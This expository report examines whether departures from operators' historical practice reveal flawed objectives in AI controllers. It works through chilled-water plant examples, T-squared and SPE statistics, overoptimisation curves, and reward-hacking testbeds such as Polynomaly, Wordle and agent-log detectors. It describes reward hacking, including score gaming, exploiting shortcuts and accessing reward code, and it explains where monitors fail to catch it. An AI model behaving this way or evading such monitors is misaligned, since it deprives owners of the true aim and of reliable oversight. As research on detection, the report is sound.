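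In a small simulated garden, a robot should water tomatoes, but its flawed objective also rewards it highly for reaching a sprinkler. The policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the safe policy in KL divergence between actions than the best policy is. The order reverses when divergence is measured by occupancy, because the safe and best policies both spend most of their time watering. The garden is deliberately simple, but occupancy also separated good policies from bad ones better than KL between actions did in three more realistic simulations.

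The guarantee rules out a large loss when the occupancy distance is small, but a large distance doesn't show that any loss has occurred. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two policies can never differ by more than 1, and the bound is uninformative once the distance passes 1. If operators never visited either region, a safe one is just as far from the log as a dangerous one. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their guarantee based on chi-squared divergence. It cannot certify an improvement over past practice if the only way to improve is through a combination of state and action that past practice never included.

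The distance is also difficult to compute, because nobody can list every combination of 50 instrument readings and 12 settings. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to give low scores to records of the safe policy and high scores to records of the new one. The average score on the new policy's records is approximately the KL between the two occupancy measures. In a plant, the network could learn any difference between the two periods, including a hotter summer or a recalibrated sensor. An engineer would have to compare periods with similar weather and loads, or the measured distance would grow even if the plant were operated in the same way.

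### T-squared and prediction error

The golden batch charts at DuPont used two statistics, both based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which readings usually vary together. The engineer rescales each reading to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation.

*Hotelling's T-squared* measures how far a new set of readings lies from the centre along the directions kept:

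T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ

Here tᵢ is the position along direction i and λᵢ is the usual variance in that direction. The *squared prediction error*, or SPE, measures what those directions fail to reproduce:

SPE = Σ eⱼ²

where eⱼ is the unexplained part of reading j.

Suppose a model has two readings, cooling load and compressor power, with a correlation of 0.9. The engineer keeps the direction in which they rise and fall together, which has a variance of 1.9, and leaves out the remaining variance of 0.1. On a very hot day, both readings may be two standard deviations above average, which gives a T-squared of 4.2 and an SPE of zero. On another day, load is one standard deviation above average and power is one below. Neither reading is unusual by itself, and T-squared is zero, but SPE is 2, which is 20 times its normal average.

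*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats T-squared as a measure of variation within known operating bounds, and SPE as a sign of new events that break the usual correlations. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using them together. A high SPE is ambiguous when an AI is operating the system. The AI may have cut the power needed for a given load, which the owners want, or a power meter may be faulty. Either would break the old relation between load and power.

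Plants that switch between several kinds of operation need a separate model for each. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) calculates both statistics for each mode and counts a sample as fault-free only if both are within their 99% limits. This works for modes already in the data. If an AI invents a new mode, no model exists for it, so the plant will look faulty however well it runs.

The statistics are still used alongside much newer software. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) connect monitoring by principal component analysis to language-model agents that diagnose faults and propose remedies in a simulated acetone plant. They note that even a correct diagnosis does not automatically determine what an operator should do.

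### Averages, extremes and timing

A controller makes many decisions, so the engineer must also decide how to combine the distances into one figure. Pan and colleagues compared the AI's choice of action in the states it reached with what the trusted policy would have done there. They did this every ten steps in 270-step traffic simulations and at every step in 200-step epidemic simulations. They then took either the mean of the distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

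Suppose that 26 of 27 distances in a traffic run are 0.02 and one is 0.80. The range is 0.78, but the mean is only 0.05, so an average can hide a brief, severe departure. If all 27 distances are 0.30, the mean is 0.30 but the range is zero, so the range can miss a departure that lasts the whole run. Pan and colleagues found that different detectors suited different tasks. The maximum would register both examples, but it tends to rise with the number of checks, even when the AI hasn't changed. Using both the mean and the maximum, with separate thresholds, seems sensible, though it would produce more alarms.

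The largest distances may be the least reliable, because in unfamiliar conditions the baseline is only a guess at what people would have done. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a policy learned from human data can act strangely in states people did not normally visit.

An alarm based on action distance can go off as soon as the AI chooses an odd setting, before the plant has responded. Measures based on outcomes react later, and weather and broken equipment also affect them. But they can detect the slow build-up of many small changes that each look trivial, though only if an instrument measures the relevant outcome.

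### Two measures in the chilled-water plant

In the invented chilled-water plant, assume again that on hot, humid afternoons operators ran two chillers in 340 records and one in 60. The AI always runs one. Its KL divergence from the operators is ln(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 5.67. The effective share of the data is 15%, because operators ran one chiller in 60 of the 400 records.

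The AI also sends out water at 9°C rather than 7°C. If the engineer treats the number of chillers and the water temperature as one combined action, and no operator ever ran one chiller at 9°C, KL and chi-squared are both infinite. The AI's behaviour is the same in the two calculations, and only the definition of an action has changed.

T-squared and SPE can give very different results. Suppose the engineer builds a model from the two-chiller records alone, using the load on each machine. Each load averages 48%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the two have a correlation of 0.98. The AI runs one machine at 96% and the other at zero, so one reading is six standard deviations above average and the other six below. T-squared is zero because the total load hasn't changed, so an alarm that used only T-squared would miss the change. SPE is 72, against a normal average of 0.02,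 so an alarm that used it would go off at once.

Neither calculation includes the value of a running backup or the physical effect of warmer water. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* (2026) simulated a plant in which each extra degree of chilled-water temperature improved the chiller's efficiency by about 3%, but above about 8°C the pump reached full speed and the system could no longer hold its supply air temperature. Going from 7°C to 9°C would be a mistake in that plant but might save energy in one with larger cooling coils, although the measured departure would be identical.

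In another case from the same work, an AI chose how many chillers to run. It learned to start the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW, which was essentially the rule already in use. The most it could have gained over a well-tuned rule was 1.3%. An AI with a sound objective may therefore depart very little from practice that is already close to the best available.

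## What a departure says about the objective

### Better results need different actions

An AI that always acted as the operators did would get the same results, so it has to act differently somewhere to do better. Owners who want an improvement should therefore expect a departure, but a flawed objective often produces one too.

The size of an improvement also sets a minimum size for the departure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive this limit for language models trained on people's preferences, but the argument works for any choice whose results roughly follow a bell curve under normal practice. Let σ be the standard deviation of those results, and K the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. For any positive number t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

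gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Suppose the operators' choices in the invented chilled-water plant made daily electricity use vary with a standard deviation of 3% on days with the same weather. The AI's saving of 12% is four standard deviations, so K must be at least 8 nats over the day's decisions. An alarm with a threshold below 8 nats a day would go off for any AI that saved that much, whether its objective was sound or flawed.

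The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the average loss is at most σ√(2K). This limit doesn't protect against rare disasters, which don't follow a bell curve.

### The weight of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an alarm should raise an owner's suspicion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the objective is flawed divided by the probability that it is sound:

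odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm | flawed) / P(alarm | sound)

An alarm multiplies the odds that an objective is flawed by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an alarm under a flawed objective divided by its probability under a sound one. If the base rate of flawed objectives is 10%, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9. Suppose that 95% of controllers with flawed objectives depart from historical practice far enough to set off the alarm, and 10% of those with sound objectives do. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, and an alarm raises the probability of a flaw to about 51%. Now suppose a stronger optimiser finds so many better methods that 80% of controllers with sound objectives set off the alarm. The ratio falls to 1.19, and an alarm raises the probability only to 11.7%.

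| | Weaker optimiser | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed controllers that set off the alarm | 95% | 95% |
| Sound controllers that set off the alarm | 10% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 9.5 | 1.19 |
| Probability of a flaw after an alarm | 51% | 11.7% |
| Probability of a flaw if no alarm goes off | 0.6% | 2.7% |

All the inputs are illustrative. A different base rate would change every probability in the table but not the likelihood ratios, which fall as sound controllers depart more often.

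A stronger optimiser will probably also exploit flaws more thoroughly, but this can't offset the increase in departures by sound controllers. If every flawed controller departed from past practice, along with 80% of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio would still be only 1.25 and the probability of a flaw 12.2%. The alarm therefore becomes weaker evidence as controllers become more capable, at least in plants with room for improvement. Where past practice is already close to the best available, an alarm would still be useful evidence of a flaw.

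When an alarm goes off, owners usually also know what the AI did and what its objective includes. For example, running the cooling-tower fans at full speed is much more suspicious if the AI's objective leaves out the fans' electricity than if it includes it.

### Wasteful operators or careful ones

An AI's departure from past practice is evidence of a mis-specified objective only if the operators wanted the right things and were reasonably good at getting them, and the operating log alone isn't enough to establish either.

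*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's observed policy as π = p(R), where the reward function R describes what the person wants and the planner p turns those wants into actions, biases and mistakes included. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

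The chilled-water plant's log fits two explanations equally well. The operators may have cared only about saving electricity, which is the AI's stated objective, but wasted it out of habit, or they may have been skilled operators who also cared about limiting wear and keeping a backup running.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. For the plant, the mirror image is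 that the operators wanted to waste electricity and were systematically bad at it. The program for the mirror image is hardly any longer than the program for the sensible explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones, and the conjecture is open to doubt. Human wants and biases are certainly complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the shortest program for that behaviour might well generate it from those wants and biases. The same reasoning would also seem to imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find laws of nature. But the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

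Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. Even a modest assumption can help a lot. Suppose the second chiller costs an extra €100 a day to run and prevents an interruption to cooling on one day in 500. If the operators weighed costs sensibly, they must have valued avoiding an interruption at €50,000 or more. The owners can compare that figure with what an interruption would cost them. It seems plausible for a clinic, but in a half-empty office block the operators more likely ran the second chiller out of habit.

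### Recovering an objective from past decisions

The chiller calculation is a very small case of *inverse optimisation*. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines this as finding an objective or constraints that would make given decisions exactly or approximately optimal. Ordinary optimisation instead finds the best decisions for a given objective. In the version described in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), the observer knows the constraints on a person's actions but not the person's objective. An engineer with a plant log is in roughly the same position.

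*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a closely related method, infers a reward function from sequences of states and actions. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to historical process data in case studies of a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor. The paper treated the logged control actions as expert demonstrations, which is itself a normative assumption.

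Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, tried inverse optimisation on real plans from a Dow chemical plant. The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order, and planners decide how long each run lasts. The team had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. After interviewing a planner, they listed seven costs that planners might care about. One was the cost of holding stock, and four were penalties for stock below or above the desired range at the start or end of a run. The other two were for irregular production cycles and gaps in production.

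The method looks for the weights, c, that make the past plans as close to optimal as possible. It minimises

Σᵢ (c·xᵢ − minₓ c·x)

plus a small penalty that favours using few costs. Here xᵢ is the plan people made in case i, and c·xᵢ is its weighted cost. The second term is the weighted cost of the best plan that was feasible at the time. A plan that is optimal under the weights adds nothing to the sum.

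Holding stock was the only cost with a known price, so an engineer would probably have started with that as the objective. A model using only this cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. A model with all seven costs gave the most accurate predictions on plans held back for testing, and its weight on the cost of holding stock was zero. The planners had mainly been avoiding shortages and keeping the cycles regular. An expert planner confirmed this and explained that running out when demand is high loses more money than holding too much when demand is low.

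An AI that minimised only the cost of holding stock would therefore have departed from the planners' practice because its objective lacked several terms. This is fairly good evidence that comparison with past decisions can expose an incomplete objective, although the comparison used the planners' original plans, most of which they revised before carrying them out.

The expert rejected two of the team's other readings of the weights. The first was that planners paid more attention to stock at the end of a run than at the start. The expert said they looked at both and, if anything, should care more about the start, because later revisions can still change the end. The second was that planners balanced production gaps against stock levels, but they hardly ever idled the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and the method couldn't penalise gaps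 heavily without contradicting those plans.

The method also cannot weigh costs missing from its list of seven. Dixit and colleagues mention one such cost, equipment wear, which they describe as hidden and hard to quantify. The interview could confirm what the planners were trying to do, but not whether those aims were right for the company.

### The over-optimisation curve

An AI with a flawed objective may still do better than the operators, up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large model's scores as the true objective. They then trained smaller models to imitate those scores, which gave them flawed objectives whose errors they could measure.

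Their simplest way to optimise was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest flawed score. The KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the change in the true score closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks where the slope is zero:

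d* = α/(2β), R(d*) = α²/(4β)

The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. Beyond that, the optimised policy is worse than the original.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain is 0.75 at both 1 and 9 nats, and falls to zero at 16. An alarm at 9 nats would correctly indicate that the objective was flawed and that the AI had gone too far. But switching back to the old policy would lose the gain of 0.75, whereas going back only to 4 nats would increase it to 1.

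Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it still held up to 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to the flawed score being wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so a threshold set at the peak for one method would be wrong for the other.

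Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those tests, GPT-4's judgements stood in for the true score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the flawed objective. Once K exceeds about ln M, increasing it further brings no more gain and risks a loss. They trained models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak true score closely followed √ln M, although ln M fitted about as well for their smallest model. The safe distance therefore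 grows with the amount of information about people's real preferences that went into the objective, but it grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only about 40%.

All three studies used language models, with another model in place of human judgement. A plant's objective is usually written by hand, so it has no obvious M. The fall may also be more sudden in a plant, since Pan and colleagues found abrupt transitions in some of their simulations. Still, a rise followed by a fall seems likely wherever a flawed objective partly overlaps with the true one. An AI that minimises electricity might first cut real waste and only later use up the safety margin.

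### Abrupt switching in the Industrial Benchmark

Sometimes the AI's behaviour is odd enough to point fairly directly to a fault in the objective. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine meant to be as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine without copying any real one. A controller adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, to keep both consumption and fatigue low, where fatigue represents mechanical wear.

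In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave the controller a further task, to bring the machine's output from 50 to a target of 70 and hold it there. The benchmark's own score counts only consumption and fatigue, so it encouraged the controller to do nothing. A score that counted only the squared gap between output and target did not penalize violent control movements, so it encouraged "bang-bang" control, in which the controller keeps switching a setting from one extreme to the other.

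If operators had always moved the controls gently, an engineer who saw this switching would be right to suspect that the objective had no term for wear or effort. The evidence is modest, since Gu and colleagues take the point from earlier control research and report no trial of the error-only score. They repaired the objective by combining all three concerns:

score = −[(target − output)/10]² − 0.005 × consumption − 0.005 × fatigue

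Even with the repaired score, DDPG, one of the learning algorithms Gu and colleagues tried, still switched the controls abruptly back and forth. They attribute this to its known tendency to overestimate the value of extreme actions. TD3, a more stable successor, held the output steady in its best runs, but one failed run drove it to 100. An engineer would have been wrong to treat either result as proof of a bad objective.

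TD3's best runs also departed from the standard controller in a way worth keeping, setting gain to its lowest value and shift to its highest instead of leaving both at neutral. When the team fixed those two settings in an ordinary controller and retuned it, its total score improved from −292 to −203. That improvement is measured by the repaired score, which may have flaws of its own. The original benchmark gives a unit of fatigue three times the weight of a unit of consumption, while the repaired score gives them equal weight, and we can't tell which weighting is right by watching the controller.

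Constant movement isn't always a bad sign. Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best policy has to keep swinging the shift setting back and forth. They also mention that engineers had to adjust the reward function in some of the real industrial tasks behind the benchmark before it properly expressed the goal. This suggests that flawed objectives are not especially rare in practice, though it doesn't give a base rate.

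### Flaws that cause no departure

The flaw in the benchmark's original score could also have gone unnoticed. If operators mostly left the controls alone, an AI whose objective encouraged it to do nothing would have looked normal.

The alarm measures how far the AI's choices are from the operators' choices, while the owners' loss depends on how far the AI's choices are from what would be best for the owners. These invented water temperatures, with an alarm threshold of 1°C, show the difference.

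| Operators | AI | Best for the owners | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 9°C | 7°C | Goes off | The alarm catches a real flaw |
| 7°C | 9°C | 9°C | Goes off | False alarm |
| 7°C | 7°C | 9°C | Silent | The alarm misses the flaw that keeps the AI at 7°C |

A flawed objective may fail to trigger the alarm for several reasons. The operators may have overlooked the same thing the objective omits, as they did with high liquid levels at Texas City. The omission may also not affect the AI's behaviour yet. In a heatwave, the chilled-water plant needs both chillers just to meet the load, so an AI that places no value on a backup will run two machines, as the operators did. The flaw will affect its behaviour only when the weather cools. A weak optimiser may also stay close to past practice because it hasn't yet found the harmful shortcut, which it could suddenly find after a software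 upgrade.

An objective learned from the log is especially likely to fail unnoticed. At Dow, the weights that best reproduced the planners' decisions included priorities that the expert rejected. An AI using those weights would probably look normal most of the time, because they were fitted to past plans. But when stocks were unusually high, it might idle the plant, which the planners would hardly ever have done deliberately.

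Even when the AI does depart, the measured distance may be tiny, as with the valve movement that trips the plant.

A small occupancy distance rules out a large loss, so a flawed objective that leaves the AI this close to past practice mainly makes the owners miss an improvement or prolongs an existing harm. This protection disappears once a new tariff or machine takes the plant into conditions the log doesn't cover.

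If silent flaws are common, far fewer than the assumed 95% of flawed controllers set off the alarm. Suppose only 60% do, compared with 80% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so an alarm lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 7.7%, while the absence of an alarm raises it to 18%. These figures are also invented, and it is unclear how often real plants would fit them. But if a very capable AI runs a wasteful plant exactly as people always did, someone should probably check its objective.

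## Tests of divergence detectors

Researchers have mostly tested divergence detectors in simulations, where they can calculate the true reward and check whether a flagged policy was harmful. Results vary so much between tasks that an owner couldn't use them to predict how well a detector would work in a new plant.

### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan and colleagues seem to have run the first direct test. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has four road-traffic tasks and one epidemic-control task. For each task, they trained neural networks of different sizes on a flawed objective, then ran each policy several times to estimate its true reward. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the others', and the team dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

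The trusted policy for each task was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and the detectors scored every other policy by its distance from that one.

The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50% on average. The epidemic task has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a detector that ranks 37 pairs correctly has an AUROC of 88.1%.

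| Task and flaw | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, scope too narrow | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

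Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Mean Jensen-Shannon tied for best on the bottleneck but did worse than chance on COVID, where acceptable policies tended to be further from the trusted policy than problematic ones were. Range Hellinger was the best on COVID but close to chance on one of the merging tasks. An engineer who didn't already know the flaw would have had no good way to choose a detector.

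The third task's objective rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks let the cars they control merge onto the motorway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop those cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer have to slow down, but the people on the ramp remain stuck. The two detectors that average over the whole run were little better than guessing, even though this failure is particularly blatant.

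Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the first task, all three detectors reach 0.824. Flagging all ten policies without examining any of them would give the same F1 score, with a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%. Range Hellinger's best scores on the narrow-scope and bottleneck tasks also equal those from flagging every policy.

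The samples are also small. The first task has only three acceptable policies, so each accounts for a third of the pairs used to compute the AUROC.

The benchmark was easier than a plant would be in several ways. The trusted policy was a trained network, so the team could obtain its probable actions in any situation, whereas logs of human operators don't cover every situation. The team also dropped the ambiguous policies, which were the hardest cases. But the labels depend on one person's judgement of how bad a result has to be to count against a policy.

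A more basic limitation is that all the policies had flawed objectives, and the acceptable ones just happened to do little harm. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which an owner would most want to know.

### The COVID case

In the epidemic task, the AI acts as a policymaker for a simulated population based partly on data from Austin, Texas. It can set social restrictions at five levels. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the current level. Its objective includes public health and the economy but omits political cost, which the true reward also includes.

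The larger networks learned to impose restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both average intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because imposing strict rules while hospitals look quiet could provoke public unrest.

Range Hellinger was good at detecting policies that restrict early, perhaps because an early intervention is a large departure over a short period. Early restriction improves both outcomes other than political cost, so it would be a better method if a government decided that political cost should not count. Many of the same alarms would then presumably be false, even though the policies had not changed.

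Even with political cost included, range Hellinger makes a serious ranking error. Its best F1 score on this task is 0.923, which, given the number of policies, means that it caught all six problematic policies with one false positive. The AUROC then implies that, barring ties, this acceptable policy was further from the trusted policy than five of the six problematic ones, so any threshold that flagged any of those five would also have flagged it.

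### Hackers and improvers in Wordle

The problem is harder for an owner who has only a log of the old policy. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, used a word game to test whether such a log can be used to tell if a new policy is *reward hacking* (raising a flawed score while doing worse at the real aim) or has merely changed.

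In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a hidden five-letter word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The flawed score gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the word quickly. A player could exploit the flawed score by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the answer.

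The players were versions of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and they chose from 156 words. A competent version produced a log of 2,000 games, with 15% random exploration so that every word had some chance of appearing. The test then measured each new policy's effective sample size as a share of the log. If that share fell below 0.05, or 100 games, the log would count as too unlike the new policy to evaluate it.

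To confirm that a policy was a hacker, the author also ran it directly and checked that its flawed score had risen and its true score had fallen. Four policies passed this check, and the author used three of them in the log test.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Share of guesses the logging policy almost never made |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly retrained, about as good | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed score but not hacking | 0.48 | 2% |
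| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three certified hackers | 0.00 | 15–16% |
| Retracted hacker, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 12% |

An alarm that went off below 0.05 would have caught all three reward-hacking policies. It would also have gone off for the best policy in the study, whose true score was about twice the logging policy's, and missed the policy that had become worse on both scores. This miss matters less, because that policy was close enough to the log to be evaluated from it. Its flawed score was estimated at 0.365 and was actually 0.355. The estimate was already below the logging policy's score of about 0.396, so an owner could have rejected the policy without running it.

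The last column separates the groups better. It counts guesses that had roughly the lowest probability random exploration allowed under the logging policy, about one in a thousand. The much better player chose very differently from the logging policy overall, but nearly always picked words that the logging policy might also have picked. The hackers often picked words that the logging policy almost never would have. A plant engineer could similarly count how often an AI chooses settings that operators hardly ever used.

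The retracted hacker is one reason to doubt that this signal would work as well elsewhere. In its first check, its true score appeared to fall by 0.051, but two repeats of the same training recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so it probably did no harm by the true score. Yet 12% of its guesses were ones the logging policy almost never made, the same share as for the policy that had become worse. According to the post, the separation held for every policy tested, but this looks like at least a partial exception.

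Another limitation is how the author built the hackers. Seven attempts to produce one by reinforcement learning failed. In the sixth, the games grew longer midway through training, as they would for a player collecting yellow tiles, and then returned to normal. The author therefore trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player that gave a lower score to any guess that might be the answer. A good player favours those guesses, so the hackers may have been bound to choose words that were rare in the log. A hacker that emerged from ordinary training might use more familiar words. The log tests also used a single random seed, and all the hackers exploited the same flawed score.

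One of the hacking models solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the model it started from, but it took more turns to do so, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Tracking only the share of games solved would have shown an improvement.

The author compared this hacker with a harmless policy about equally far from the log, to test whether anything in the log pointed to hacking specifically and not just to distance. Distance was measured by the variance of the weights used in off-policy evaluation. Three of six diagnostics, including effective sample size, separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the log. But to pass, a diagnostic also had to follow the estimated gap between the flawed and true scores clearly more closely than it followed the variance. None met this requirement, though effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where it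 needed 0.50.

This failure is inconclusive because the estimates of the gap came from the same weights that had already proved unreliable for this hacker. For the other two hackers, the author couldn't find a harmless policy as far from the log as they were, because making the slightly retrained policy's choices random enough to move it that far also made it play poorly.

### Detectors that use other information

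Some recent detectors have better headline figures, but most of them depend on information that a plant owner wouldn't have.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a system of six detectors, tested in 15 simulated environments that included Atari games and walking robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. Two of the detectors compare the flawed reward with the true one, so an owner who has no measure of the true aim can't use them. Another looks for unauthorised access to the code that calculates the reward.

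Only one of the six detectors closely resembles a divergence alarm. It learns which action normally follows the previous two, and flags an episode whose actions are more than two standard deviations more surprising than usual. It had 77.6% precision and 81.2% recall on the category of hacking it was meant to catch. Removing it lowered the full system's F1 score only slightly, from 0.800 to 0.787, while removing the detector that tracks the ratio of flawed to true reward lowered the score to 0.758.

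The team also tested general methods of finding unusual behaviour. The best was a neural network that learned to reproduce normal episodes and flagged any it reproduced badly. It had 72.4% precision and 67.1% recall, which is respectable for a method of this kind. However, experts had already certified its training episodes as free of hacking, which can be hard to do for a plant log, as the start-ups at Texas City show.

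There is also some doubt about which method the headline figures measure. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a later version of the work by Akter, Shihab and Sharma, reports the same precision and recall for the same number of labelled episodes but attributes them to a different method. The later method makes controlled changes, for example to an answer's format, and checks whether the score depends on things that shouldn't matter. Until someone reproduces the figures, they are weak evidence for either method.

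Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on 5,689 labelled attempts by AI agents at computer tasks. On a separate test set, it caught 83% of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its AUROC was 94.7%. The method places attempts with similar labels close together and draws a boundary between hacks and the rest. It doesn't measure distance from normal practice, and its training requires thousands of known hacks and non-hacks. A plant owner is unlikely to have that many known cases of flawed objectives.

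The network also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Its AUROC fell to 62.1% when its input contained only the task, commands and outputs. A second network, trained from the start without the reasoning, reached 76.3% and caught 23% of the hacks at the same false-alarm rate. This result is more relevant to plants because an ordinary controller records settings and readings but doesn't explain its choices. Many of the hacks that the second network missed consisted of opening and searching files, much as honest attempts did. But Belenky and colleagues also cite a large language model that caught 44% from a similar record, so the actions contain some evidence of hacking.

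Another approach is to monitor training for the start of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on six training runs in which answers were scored against written criteria. The detector used the tasks, the model's answers and the visible scores, without comparing the model with any earlier way of working. It located the start of hacking better than general-purpose AI agents did. Those agents often recognised that hacking had happened, but sometimes dated it too early, because of superficial features of the answers, or too late, after the shortcut had become dominant. An owner could use this approach only with access to the training records.

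### Expert review of unusual flights

None of these tests compared how an AI ran a plant with a log of how people had run it, and no field test of that kind is well known. The nearest evidence from real operations comes from aviation, where analysts compare each flight with many others and ask experts about the unusual ones. These studies show how experts judge deviations from normal practice in a dangerous operation, but they can't show whether deviations reveal a flawed AI objective, because they compare people with other people.

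Many departures from historical practice have ordinary explanations. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) classed 9.5% of the flight tracks at Las Vegas airport in January 2018 as anomalous, and 42% of those were helicopters. The study treated tour, medical and television helicopters as known patterns and labeled only risky operations and faulty data "notable". A separate baseline for helicopters would presumably have removed many of the alarms.

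In *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016), domain experts checked the anomalies that several methods had found among the 100 flights each ranked most unusual out of 20,000. These included odd sequences of switch changes and deviations from the normal glide path. Nobody had labelled the full set, so the study couldn't measure what share of the dangerous flights each method had found.

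*Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013) gives more detail about the experts' opinions. The data covered the last six nautical miles before touchdown for 10,528 Airbus A320 flights. One detection method compared the whole approach with those of other flights, and a second compared individual moments. Each flagged the most unusual 0.5% of flights, and the two lists overlapped, giving 88 flights in total. Li chose 16 of these to represent the different patterns and asked four airline pilots whether each was abnormal and whether it was hazardous.

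All four pilots judged one approach hazardous because the aircraft came in high, fast and descending steeply. They considered another approach normal, though the methods had flagged it because the air pressure was high on a cold day. A third flight, one of the most unusual in the data, had an odd pattern of engine thrust in a strong headwind. All four pilots thought the flight normal, and one called the thrust pattern a very good technique that saved fuel and reduced noise.

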